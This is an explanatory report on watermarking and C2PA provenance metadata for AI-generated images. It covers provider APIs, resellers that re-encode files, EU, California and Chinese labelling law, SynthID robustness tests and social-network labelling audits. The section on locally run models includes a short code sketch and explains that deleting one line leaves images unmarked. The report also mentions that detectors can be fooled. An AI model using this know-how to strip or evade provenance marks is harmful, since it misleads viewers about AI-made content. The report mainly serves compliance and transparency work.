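Customers used Amazon's own image model, Nova Canvas, through Bedrock, the service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AI models from several companies. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025) states that the model puts an invisible watermark in every image and adds C2PA metadata recording the model, the platform and the type of task. The document lists settings for the prompt, a negative prompt (things to leave out), the image's dimensions, its quality, how closely to follow the prompt, and a seed, but none for the watermark or metadata.

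Customers could set a seed on Nova Canvas even though its images carried a watermark they had no documented way to remove. Google never allowed that combination on Imagen. Nova Canvas shows, as Veo did, that a provider can offer seeds without requiring customers to turn off the watermark. It doesn't prove that repeating a seed reproduced the exact image, because AWS doesn't promise identical pixels.

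A later page, AWS's *Nova Canvas*, advertises "built-in controls for watermarking", which probably means that Amazon builds the watermark in, rather than that customers can turn it on or off. The page's sample request sets only the prompt, the number of images and their size. The page gives 30 September 2026 as the model's end date. After a shutdown, Bedrock customers would have to choose another company's image model, whose marks could be different.

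Adobe is the most explicit about what customers can't change. *Generative AI content transparency* (2026) says that automatic C2PA metadata "cannot be turned off" and cites new laws as the reason. Visible watermarks are optional, and customers can add them with tools in Adobe's apps. In August 2026, Adobe began extending the metadata to more of its products, including to images made in its apps with supported models from other companies. The page mentions Firefly, Adobe's family of image models, but not the Firefly API.

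Adobe's metadata may include a separate identifier for each use of generative AI. Because the identifier isn't in the pixels, it doesn't prevent repeatable images.

In *Firefly API* (2026), a customer on Adobe's forum said Firefly images carry C2PA metadata and asked about keeping each original untouched on their company's server while publishing a resized copy with a visible disclosure. The published copy would have no valid metadata unless the resizing software wrote a new manifest. A company can therefore lose the machine-readable mark even when it is trying to be open about using AI.

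The German company Black Forest Labs also signs every image from its API. Its *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs* (2026) says the signed metadata includes the name and version of the FLUX model and the time, but no prompt, account or internet address. The company "optionally" embeds an invisible watermark so that a checker can recover the metadata if someone strips it. The page doesn't mention a setting for the watermark or say whether the customer or the company chooses to add it.

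Its description of the process lists the watermark as the last step, after the software has hashed and signed the image, yet the same page includes watermarking among the changes that cause a hash mismatch. The steps are probably not in strict order, since adding a watermark at the end would invalidate the company's own signature.

OpenAI and Google promise metadata on images from their current models, and also a watermark unless the image is too plain to hold one. Adobe and Black Forest Labs promise only metadata, which is a weaker minimum.

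### Stability AI and xAI

Stability AI's models are available on Bedrock too. For Stable Image Ultra, AWS's *Stable Image Ultra request and response* describes a reply containing the seeds, a note on whether a filter blocked the request, and the images. None of these fields reports whether the images are marked. The images could still be marked, because they arrive in base64, which writes a file's exact bytes as text and would preserve any metadata in the file or watermark in the pixels.

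xAI's API lets customers choose the number of images (up to ten), their aspect ratio, their resolution and how they are delivered, according to the company's *Image & Video Overview*, updated on 17 November 2026. The guide doesn't mention watermarks or provenance metadata. *No external tools needed* (2026), a post on the technology blog Roboin, lists xAI's Grok among the services that embed C2PA metadata, but it gives no evidence and doesn't distinguish the app from the API.

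Deployers can check for C2PA metadata themselves by saving the file exactly as it arrives and opening it in a free C2PA checker, which will show a manifest if there is one. They can't rule out an invisible watermark this way, because only the matching detector can read it.

### Resellers that re-encode the file

Many deployers buy from a reseller that offers dozens of companies' models through one API. The reseller sends the request to the original provider, receives the marked file and passes the image on to the deployer. The marks are unaffected if the reseller passes on the same bytes. If it changes the format or compression, its software decodes the file into pixels and writes a new file, which has no manifest unless the reseller adds one.

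Copying the old manifest to the new file doesn't help, because its hash describes the original and no longer matches. The reseller needs to use its own certificate to sign a new manifest that refers to the old one. Even then, some checkers will not identify the original provider. OpenAI's checker reports C2PA metadata as detected only if OpenAI issued the manifest, so it would return "not_detected" for C2PA on a re-signed image. The same check could still find SynthID, which would usually survive a single round of ordinary compression.

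Runware, one such reseller, lets customers set the compression quality of images from xAI's model. xAI's overview lists no compression setting, so Runware probably compresses the images on its own servers. For a model from Black Forest Labs, Runware's *FLUX.2 [flex]* gives JPG as the default output format. It is harder to tell whether Runware converts these files itself or requests JPGs from Black Forest Labs. A customer who needs the metadata should test a file from the reseller, since the original provider's documentation can't confirm that the reseller's files keep it. Black Forest Labs limits its promise to services where it "controls the output pipeline".

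In these cases, every image still leaves the original provider's generator with a mark, but the deployer never receives the marked file. If the card firm reads that Black Forest Labs signs every image, then buys the same model elsewhere, it may believe that all the pictures it sells are signed when none are.

Resellers can also add marks. Segmind, another reseller, says that few of the models it offers come with C2PA metadata, and that it is building a tool to mark the output of all of them. It had not released the tool when it wrote this. Adobe already signs images that other companies' models make inside its apps.

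### Models that run on the user's machine

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Black Forest Labs sells FLUX through its API and also publishes the weights of some versions. The company's servers play no part when somebody runs the downloaded model, so any marking has to happen on that person's computer. In outline, the program looks like this:

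```python
image = model.generate("a fox in a raincoat", seed=42)
image = add_watermark(image)
image.save("fox.png")
```

The second line adds the mark. A user who deletes that line gets the same fox without a watermark, and the model works as before. Stable Diffusion, the first widely used image model of this kind, was released in 2022 with a similar script, and users could remove the watermark with one small edit.

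A user running the model on a local machine needs no skill in attacking watermarks to get an unmarked picture, because they can save the picture before the software adds the mark. A deployer using an API with a fixed mark receives a marked picture and has to damage the mark without spoiling the image.

Signing a file's metadata as Black Forest Labs requires the company's private key. If the company shipped that key with the model, anyone could extract it and sign anything in the company's name, including images from other models. Black Forest Labs therefore doesn't let third parties use its certificates. People who run the model themselves need their own certificate and signing software, and the company says they are responsible for any marking the law requires of them.

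These images lower coverage in the full sense because they have no mark even when first generated. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images come from APIs with fixed marks and 200 come from downloaded models, and that a quarter of those 200 are made with the marking step left in. Then 850 of the 1,000 are marked. The APIs can't raise that figure because they already mark every image they produce.

A hosting company can also combine the two routes by downloading FLUX, running it on its own servers and selling access through an API. Its customers may see the same model name that Black Forest Labs uses. If the card firm bought "FLUX" from Black Forest Labs, it could get a signed file. A reseller that forwards the request could return a re-encoded file, and a host that runs the weights itself could return a file with whatever marks it has chosen to add.

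## What the law requires and what it leaves to choice

Most large image APIs now add hidden marks that customers cannot switch off, partly because of the law. The European Union, California and China all require a machine-readable mark on AI-generated images, but allow more freedom over the visible label. Their rules differ on whether the company that runs the model or the company that sells the finished app must add the hidden mark. This largely determines whether an API provider can lawfully let customers turn it off.

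### The marking duty in the EU

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their method must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

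The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what the AI Act means by reliable, robust, interoperable and effective. A reliable method identifies the provider's images when nobody has altered them. A robust method still identifies them after ordinary edits and deliberate attacks. Interoperable methods let people check images from different companies without knowing which technique each company used, and an effective method is one people can use in practice to recognise AI content. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the authorities enforcing it will probably start from them.

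Article 50(2) requires a mark that software can find and read without human help, so a visible label doesn't satisfy it. Anyone who might see the picture must also have a way to check it and get a result they can read, so a mark without a detector doesn't satisfy it either.

Article 50(2) makes three exceptions to its marking requirement, none of them for a customer's wishes. They cover standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter what the customer put in, and systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. The European Commission counts removing red-eye, dust spots or noise as standard editing. Inserting a person into a photograph, or removing one in a way that changes its meaning, requires a mark. An editing API may receive both kinds of request, so marking everything is easier for its provider than sorting them. The Commission also excludes icon-scale graphics, which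 are often too small to hold a watermark.

### Who is a provider and who is a deployer

Under the Act, a provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The marking duty applies to providers. A deployer's main duty for images, under Article 50(4), is to tell viewers when an image is a deepfake, meaning that it resembles real people, places, objects or events and could pass as authentic.

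EU law may treat a business that builds a product on an image API as a provider, even though people in software would ordinarily call it a deployer. The greeting-card firm wrote an app, put its own name on it and offers it to the public. The European Commission uses almost exactly this case as an example of a provider, describing a company that offers an image generator on the EU market under its own name. The app is the firm's AI system even though the firm didn't train the model.

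It is less clear whether Article 50 applies to the API provider itself. The article covers AI systems, and the Commission says it does not explicitly apply to general-purpose AI models. Under the Act's recitals, a model becomes a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. An image API could be either. If a customer can use it "without the need for modifications or additional components", the company looks like the provider of a system and has to mark the output. If the API supplies a bare model for others to build on, the company looks like a model supplier, and the Commission only encourages model suppliers to add marks.

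A marketing team may use an image API's pictures as they arrive, while a card firm may build an app around the same API. The provider can't tell from a request which kind of customer sent it, but marking every image protects the provider in both cases. OpenAI's decision to leave its text watermark to API customers fits better with reading the law as putting the duty to mark on the customer who builds the app. No court has decided who has that duty.

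If the API counts as a system, letting customers turn marking off is hard to reconcile with Article 50(2). The European Commission expects transparency to be part of the system's design, regardless of who deploys or uses it. A provider that lets any customer remove the only mark has not ensured that its output is marked. It could try to argue that its customers add their own marks, but the guidelines describe reliance on upstream companies or specialist suppliers and don't mention reliance on customers.

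Companies outside the EU have the same duties if people in the EU use their systems' output. But use that a company could not foresee or did not authorise should not on its own bring that company under the Act.

### When business output can stay unmarked

The European Commission accepts that some industrial and business systems don't need marking or detection. Three conditions apply, and a company must meet all of them:

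1. The output is strictly technical, such as engineering designs, technical instructions, or production steps before the result is finished and released.
2. Only a limited group of people, defined in advance, will see it, and they see it as part of their work within the provider's or deployer's organisation.
3. The company doesn't intend the output to leave the organisation or to be usable by outsiders, and has safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as access limited by job role.

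A manufacturer whose engineers generate gearbox diagrams on a closed system could qualify. The card firm's public app could not qualify, because the Commission excludes all consumer-facing systems. An advertising agency that generates mood boards for a client would also have trouble qualifying, since a mood board is hardly technical and the client is outside the agency.

Under a separate rule in the EU's guidance, only the final output needs a mark in closed production workflows for film, animation, games or advertising. A studio could generate 200 unmarked versions of a background, paint over one and mark the finished scene. This rule is the guidance's clearest support for an API setting that leaves intermediate images unmarked. But the guidance doesn't say how an API provider would know that an image is a draft, and a request for a draft looks the same as a request for a final image.

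### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) doesn't name a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, sets out one way to comply. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues were among six independent experts who drafted it. Signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond the Act, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page of the same title.

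The Code also affects companies that don't sign it. If the European Commission has assessed a code as adequate, the authorities mainly check whether signatories follow it. Other companies have to show that their own methods work, and the Commission suggests that they compare those methods with the Code and explain the gaps. They can also expect more requests for information.

For images, the Code requires two layers of marking, which are signed, time-stamped metadata recording that AI generated or altered the file, and an invisible watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that both are required because no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements for content that people can share online. A company can use one technique in future if it can prove that the result is at least as good. Fingerprints and logs of past output may supplement the two layers but can't replace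 them.

An API that marks ordinary images with only metadata or only a watermark therefore doesn't meet the Code, even if the customer can't switch that mark off. The Code doesn't provide for a customer who wants neither mark.

Signatories must also prohibit customers and others from intentionally removing or tampering with marks, either in their terms of use or in the system's documentation. This prohibition covers only metadata, so a customer who deliberately removes the watermark but leaves the signed record alone doesn't breach the term the Code requires, though a provider can write a wider one. The Code makes exceptions for security audits, research, and processing that has to change the metadata to keep it accurate. The card firm could therefore replace OpenAI's signed record with a new one describing its own crop and logo.

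Signatories also agree not to sell or promote tools meant to circumvent machine-readable marks, which would include watermark removers. An API setting that turns off watermarking is probably not such a tool, since it keeps the provider from adding a mark rather than circumventing an existing one. This hardly helps the provider, because the output would still lack the two layers.

The Code (Bontcheva et al.) relaxes the rule on tampering for open-source systems and models. Signatories don't have to forbid users from removing the marks and only need to tell them in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice. A ban would be hard to reconcile with licences that let anyone change the software. The Code also notes that a program running on a user's own computer may be unable to keep a signing key secret.

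Article 50 also applies to open-source image generators. The European Commission says that providers of open-source systems have to mark the output, but those who publish only a component, such as model weights, don't. A start-up that downloads free weights and builds a public image app on them becomes the app's provider and has to mark every picture, even if the weights came without a watermark.

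The visible label is optional for providers. The Code encourages them to include a function that lets customers add a label "at their own discretion" when they generate an image. This helps deployers who have to disclose deepfakes, but they remain responsible for the disclosure whether or not the API offers the function. A realistic picture of a head of government might need a visible label, but a cartoon fox does not, because it is not a deepfake.

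EU rules also limit what the hidden mark should contain. The European Commission says the mark concerns how the content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A watermark payload can therefore identify the model, but one that identifies each end user would conflict with the guidance and might also breach data protection law.

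### Dates and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the EU market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking and detection duty. Companies don't have to go back and mark images made before 2 August.

Imagen was already on the market, so this rule would have let Google keep its watermark switch until December. Google planned to shut the models down before then, but hasn't linked the shutdown to the law.

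The next deadline, 2 February 2027, comes from the Code and binds only signatories. By then they must make it possible to check for watermarks without trying every company's detector in turn. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest that companies could accept queries through a common access method, build a shared detector, or put a publicly readable "signpost" in each image that indicates which detector to use.

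A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. If the card firm has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine is €120,000, compared with €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. National authorities enforce the rules in most cases, but the Commission's AI Office does so when the same company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it.

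### An EU app with the watermark switched off

Suppose the card firm sells its app to consumers in Germany. It uses an API with a default-on watermark and no signed metadata, as Imagen seems to have had, and it switched the watermark off to get repeatable images. When a customer generates the fox and sends it to her sister, the file has no mark of any kind.

The card firm has to fix this because it is the provider of an AI system that generates images, and its name is on the app. The editing exceptions don't apply to a fox generated from scratch, and the business exception doesn't cover a consumer app. The woman in Hamburg has no duty under Article 50 because her use is personal. The European Commission discusses a very similar case, in which a person who makes deepfakes for a private Christmas card doesn't have to label them, but the system's provider still has to mark them.

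The API provider may also be responsible. If its API is itself an AI system, the provider has supplied unmarked output and could also be fined. If it supplies only a model, Article 50 probably doesn't apply to it. The card firm remains responsible in either case. The two companies could agree by contract who pays for the marking or who compensates the other for a fine, but they can't transfer the firm's legal duty.

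The obvious way to comply is to switch the watermark back on. The European Commission allows a provider to rely on a mark added by an upstream model provider, as long as the mark meets the Act's requirements. The card firm is still responsible for showing that the mark meets them. It can use the API provider's test results, but it should also test images after its own software has shrunk and compressed them, because the file its customer receives is the output that matters.

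The API's fixed watermark doesn't guarantee that the app complies, because it supplies only one of the Code's two layers. To provide the other, the firm can resize the image, add its logo, and then sign the finished JPEG with its own certificate. It would have to do this even if the API had signed the file, because the firm's software loses that signature when it converts the image to JPEG.

The firm must also make sure the woman's sister can check the picture. It could link to the API provider's detector, if that detector is open to the public and recognises images made through the API. A detector limited to the provider's own consumer products would not meet this requirement.

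If the firm still needs repeatable images, it can leave the API's watermark off and add a different one before the customer gets the file. The steps would be:

```python
image = api.generate("a fox in a raincoat", seed=42, watermark=False)
image = resize_and_add_logo(image)
image = add_invisible_watermark(image)
save_and_sign(image, "fox.jpg")
```

On this route, images have no mark when they pass between the API and the firm's server, but have two by the time they reach a customer. The firm's resizing doesn't affect the watermark, because the firm adds it afterwards. For the card firm, the arrangement complies with Article 50(2), so using an off switch isn't unlawful in itself. But the firm has to supply a suitable watermark, a signing certificate, tests and a public detector, all of which it gave up when it changed one setting to false. A small company would usually do better to accept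 the API's mark.

The compliance deadline also depends on when the app went on sale. If the firm launched it in May 2026, it had until 2 December to comply. If it launched in September, it had to comply from the first day, even if the underlying API was years old, because the app is the firm's own, new system.

The result changes if the firm has no app and its own designers use the API to draw cards that it sells in shops. The firm is then a deployer, because it is using somebody else's system. The marking duty falls on the API provider, if the API counts as a system, and the firm must disclose any deepfakes. This case is harder for a provider that lets customers switch the watermark off, because nobody further down the chain has a legal duty to put one back, so the provider can't assume that the customer will do the marking.

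### California's two disclosures

California's rules also began to apply on 2 August 2026. Senate Bill 942 created the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a chapter of the state's Business and Professions Code, and Assembly Bill 853 postponed it from January to August and added duties for other kinds of company. The Act calls a visible label a "manifest disclosure" and a hidden mark a "latent disclosure". The term "manifest disclosure" is unrelated to a C2PA manifest, which is hidden.

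The version of the Act that took effect in August required covered companies to offer users the option of a visible label on images, video and audio. The hidden mark was compulsory. Where feasible and reasonable, it had to give the company's name, the name and version of the AI system, the date and time, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website. The mark had to be detectable by the company's free detection tool and, to the extent technically feasible, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".

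As TechInformed notes, the statute doesn't name C2PA, but it requires hidden marks to follow widely accepted industry standards. Signed metadata can hold all the required details but doesn't fit the rule on removal well, so a company might put the details in the metadata and a short identifier in a watermark. If every image gets a new identifier, customers can't reproduce an image pixel for pixel.

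### The end of the user threshold

The Act originally covered only companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users and were publicly accessible in California. That left out small image apps, and it was unclear whether an API provider had to count only its direct customers or also the people using those customers' apps.

The threshold no longer exists. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that California enacted Senate Bill 1000 on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. The Act now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, whatever its size. The card firm could be covered because of its own app, if writing an app around another company's model counts as producing such a system. The Act's wording allows that reading but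 doesn't settle the question, whereas the EU's reference to a provider's "own name or trademark" does.

SB 1000 also rewrites the duties on detection, provenance and licensing. TechInformed reported in August, while the bill was still before the legislature, that it would drop the duty to offer a visible label, let companies use compliant third-party tools, and shorten the deadline for ending a non-compliant licence from 96 hours to 72. If those parts passed unchanged, California now leaves the visible label entirely to companies and their customers, and the 96-hour deadline described below is now 72 hours.

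### Whether the licence clause forbids an off switch

The Act has a separate rule for companies that license their AI systems to others. In the version in force in August, the licensor had to require licensees by contract to "maintain the system's capability to include a disclosure" of the hidden kind. If the licensor learned that a licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer do this, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

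Read literally, this clause doesn't forbid an off switch. A system with watermarking turned off is still capable of adding a watermark, and a customer who uses a setting that the provider built has not modified the system. The 96-hour deadline would apply to a licensee that deleted the watermarking code, but not to one that used the switch.

Read literally, the law requires licensees only to keep the capability to mark images, so a licensee could comply without ever using it. That result is odd, and a court might hold that the legislature meant licensees to leave the mark on. But the legislature could have written that licensees must include the disclosure, and it did not.

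Another part of the Act probably determines what an API provider must do. Under the Business and Professions Code, a covered provider "shall include a latent disclosure" in AI-generated images that its system creates. When the card firm sends an API request, the provider's system creates the picture on the provider's servers. The duty has no exception for a customer who declines the mark, whereas the rule on visible labels, a few lines earlier, expressly gives users an option. This contrast suggests that the legislature considered choice and limited it to the visible label.

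The licence clause makes more sense for a company that runs a copy of the system on its own machines. The original provider can't add marks there, so it has to rely on a contract. An API customer never receives a copy, so it may not be a licensee. On this reading, an API switch that removes every hidden mark breaches the provider's own duty, regardless of its contracts. A switch that removes the watermark but leaves the metadata is easier to defend, although the provider would have to explain why the remaining mark was as hard to remove as technically feasible.

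SB 1000's changes to the licensing rules could alter the argument about licensees, but they would matter less to API providers if the direct duty to include a hidden mark remained.

### Penalties and later duties in California

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that left its images unmarked for 30 days would owe at least $150,000. The Act doesn't specify whether each unmarked image is also a separate violation. If it were, 1,000 images would cost $5 million, so a large API provider has good reason to comply. The state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, and a provider that loses also pays their legal costs.

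A licensee that keeps using a system after losing its licence can face a court order and legal fees under the Act. The $5,000 penalty originally applied only to covered providers, but AB 853 extended it to any "violator", which could include the licensee.

AB 853 also extends the rules on hidden marks beyond the companies that generate images. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly supply a system that fails to place the required disclosures. This could affect the image models that people run at home, whose marking step is easy to delete. A site might comply by distributing the marking code with the model, since the rule covers the system it supplies, not what users later do to it. From the same date, large online platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data from uploads, as far as technically feasible.

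### China's rule on removing the visible label

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) deal with a customer's request for an unlabelled image more directly than EU or California law does. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with three other agencies, and they have applied since 1 September 2025. They distinguish "explicit" labels, which people can see or hear, from "implicit" labels, which are hidden in the file's data. A company offering an image generator to the public generally has to add both when the image could confuse or mislead people.

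Article 9 lets a user ask for content without the explicit label. The provider may agree once its user agreement has made clear that the user is responsible for labelling and using the content. It must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the unlabelled content. The card firm could ask a Chinese API provider for a picture of a fox with no text in the corner, but the firm would then have to label the picture itself where the rules require it.

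A field such as the one ByteDance offered for its visible notice can fit this rule, but only if the provider also has suitable terms and logs. An anonymous customer who could set the field to false without accepting any terms would fall outside the exception.

Article 9 doesn't extend to the implicit label, so the company must still put metadata in the file that identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the company's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage the company to add a digital watermark but don't require it. They also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or to provide tools or services for doing so.

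The customer therefore cannot turn off the hidden mark but can decline the visible one, and the refusal is recorded. A screenshot of the unlabelled fox image has neither mark. The provider's log still shows who received the original, but an investigator with only the screenshot lacks the reference number and would need a surviving watermark or a search for similar images to connect the picture with that log.

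## How often marks survive, get read and reach viewers

The card firm's fox image left OpenAI's servers with a signed manifest and an invisible watermark. The stranger with the phone learns nothing from these marks unless at least one survives, software reads it, and somebody shows the stranger the result. Good invisible watermarks survive ordinary editing very well. Most of the information is lost later, because social networks label marked files inconsistently and viewers misread the labels they do see.

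### Survival under ordinary edits

Google published a detailed test of SynthID on images in October 2025. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, resized them to 512 by 512 pixels and watermarked them with SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners. They then applied 30 common changes in six groups: colour, noise, overlays, image quality, spatial changes and combinations of these. Software picked the strength of each change at random from a set range in one round and used the most severe setting in the other. The team set each detector's threshold to allow 0.1% false positives on average under the most severe settings.

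SynthID-O's detector found 99.98% of the watermarks after changes of random strength and 99.72% after the most severe ones. The researchers ran the same test on seven rival systems. The table shows the detection rates for SynthID-O and five of those rivals, with the rivals' figures rounded.

| Watermark | All changes, random strength | All changes, most severe | Spatial changes, most severe | Combinations, most severe |
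|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O (Google) | 99.98% | 99.72% | 99.97% | 98.06% |
| WAM (Meta) | 91% | 83% | 76% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 89% | 77% | 52% | 31% |
| TrustMark-Q (Adobe) | 79% | 69% | 26% | 21% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 16% | 27% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 70% | 60% | 50% | 7% |

Overlays, the group of changes closest to adding the card firm's logo, had almost no effect on detection for any system. Spatial changes and combinations of changes caused most of the detection failures. StegaStamp's detector found every watermark under severe noise but only about one in six after severe spatial changes. The card firm combines changes when it shrinks its fox picture, compresses it and adds a logo. The picture would very probably keep a SynthID watermark but could easily lose one from another system.

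The usefulness of a fixed watermark therefore depends on its method. If an API's guide lists an invisible watermark but gives no test results, a deployer can't tell whether it will hold up like SynthID-O or like InvisMark.

Some systems also visibly damage images to make their watermarks robust. For each system, Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 ratings from people who looked for flaws in 1,000 AI-generated images, with and without the watermark. StegaStamp added the most visible flaws and SynthID-O the fewest.

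Reading SynthID's payload is harder than detecting the watermark. Without error correction, the decoder got 89.46% of the bits right under the most severe combinations of edits, which leaves about 14 errors in a 136-bit payload. A provider that wants the payload to identify a model or a customer after heavy editing would have to use some of those bits for error correction.

The headline figure is probably a best case. Google tested its own product, chose the changes and set their ranges by hand, stopping roughly where a picture would look heavily tampered with. The rivals ran on their default settings. The test images were photographs, but customers also generate logos, sketches and pixel art, which Gowal and colleagues describe as harder to watermark. Users may also crop or compress pictures more heavily than Google did in its test.

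An outside test supports the main result on far fewer files. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026, then downloaded copies where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, but OpenAI's and Google's checkers still found the signals they look for. These were most likely SynthID watermarks, since both checkers read SynthID and the networks had stripped most of the metadata. TikTok consistently wrote new C2PA metadata into the files it had labelled, so copies downloaded from TikTok could still be identified as AI-made from that metadata.

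Determined attackers can defeat these marks. Indicator, a news site that investigates online deception, reported in August 2026 that it had fooled all but one of the detectors it found from AI companies.

### Who can read a watermark

In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone who signs in. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, describes it as a way to check for content from Google AI or from "our industry partners". Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, lists the companies covered as Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. The website covers more than the Gemini app's check, which is limited to Google's own tools.

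The site reports whether it found a watermark and, for video and audio, which segments have one. According to Rijo, Google acknowledges in its guidance for the site that the detector can, very rarely, flag unwatermarked content, and advises people to gather more than one piece of evidence before deciding.

Google's count of content marked with SynthID has grown quickly. In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues put it at over ten billion images and video frames. Rijo reports that by May 2026 Google was claiming more than 100 billion images and videos. The figure had passed 180 billion by October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). These counts don't show what share of AI-made images and videos carries SynthID, because nobody knows how many exist.

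Far fewer people check for the watermark. Google says it receives about a million verification requests a day. If the total really rose by 80 billion between 19 May and 7 October, Google and its partners were marking roughly 570 million items a day, or 570 for every request. Gowal and colleagues made the decoder fast because they expected it to run far more often than the encoder, with social networks and search engines scanning most of what people share. Some companies may already run such scans privately, and Google's request figure would probably not include them.

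The public tools can't be used to screen uploads in bulk. Google's terms forbid bulk checking by software. OpenAI's checker has an API, but it accepts only one file per request, and OpenAI strictly caps the number of requests. Newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators can apply for more access, but OpenAI excludes general business uses such as commercial fraud prevention. A small social network wanting to screen every upload would probably need a separate agreement with each company.

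OpenAI's free checker gives separate results for C2PA metadata and SynthID, and they differ in how much detail they include. An intact C2PA manifest can show which model made the image and when. A SynthID watermark result may include neither, so someone with the original file could learn much more than someone with a screenshot, which doesn't carry the manifest.

A deployer can also use the checker on its own product. OpenAI advises API customers to keep an original and test sample files after editing, conversion and publishing. The card firm could run fifty finished cards through the checker and count how many still have a watermark. That count would be a better guide to its own images than Google's laboratory figures.

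### Why "not detected" is weak evidence

SynthID-O's detection rate of over 99% applies only to images that were watermarked, and someone checking an unfamiliar picture doesn't know whether it was. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked files from ten widely used AI tools for machine-readable marks before posting them, and found SynthID only on those from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway. A perfect SynthID detector would have returned "not detected" for AI-generated pictures from the other seven, including Adobe's and Grok's, which carried signed metadata instead.

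A careful person could try each company's detector, but many companies don't offer one. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies and found them for six.

What the result means also depends on where the checker got the file. If a journalist has a supposed original from an OpenAI model that marks everything it generates, "not_detected" for both signals is a strong hint that the file was changed or came from somewhere else. The journalist can learn almost nothing from the same result on a small, blurry copy from a messaging group.

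### Whether social networks show a label

Few people will ever upload a picture to a detector, so most will find out that AI made it only if the social network checks the file and shows a label. Several audits have tested whether networks do this by posting AI-generated files and counting how many were labeled.

Indicator published its first test of how platforms label AI content in October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool.

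In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every network except Instagram had improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test on 21 September, after the EU's marking rules began to apply. They made 17 photorealistic files with ten AI tools, posted them from a new account and checked them for labels 24 hours later.

| Network | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
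|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 videos (63%) |

In September the four networks labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Among still images, which YouTube's test didn't include, Instagram labelled eight of nine, and TikTok and X labelled four of nine each, for a total of 16 of 27, or 59%.

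Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% looks like a real improvement, since in September it labelled the files from all three companies whose tools Indicator had used. But the two tests used different files and accounts, and Indicator found that even the upload device could affect the result. The September test also took place on one day and had only 17 uploads, each of which accounts for about six percentage points of the rate.

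Missing marks don't fully explain the missing labels. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it didn't label signed images from OpenAI, Adobe or Runway. X doesn't disclose how it detects AI content. It labelled files from its sister company's Grok and from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway, but missed all others, including signed files from Adobe and from CapCut, TikTok's sister app. Gemini, OpenAI and Runway were the only tools in the test whose files carried SynthID. X may be reading that watermark or accepting signatures only from certain companies, but the test can't show which.

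Labelling also depends on the type of metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that in Indicator's March audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. The three did worse with images from Meta's generator, which used an older, unsigned metadata field defined by IPTC. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of those images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them.

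A label may also be hard to find. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts and looked at where the AI labels appeared. Every label on TikTok and X was directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest were in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open.

### Labels on posts by real users

Audits that upload files straight from the generator make the networks look better than they would on real users' posts, because the files' marks are still intact. Real users' posts have often passed through other apps first, and some users don't want a label.

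Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also examined 500 of the posts they had collected, with two or three researchers judging each one. They had found 400 of these by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and the other 100 by searching for words about AI. Among the 400, they identified 43 deepfakes, using the European Commission's guidelines to define the term. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a label from the network or the creator. The deepfakes among all 500 posts had a median of 160,000 views.

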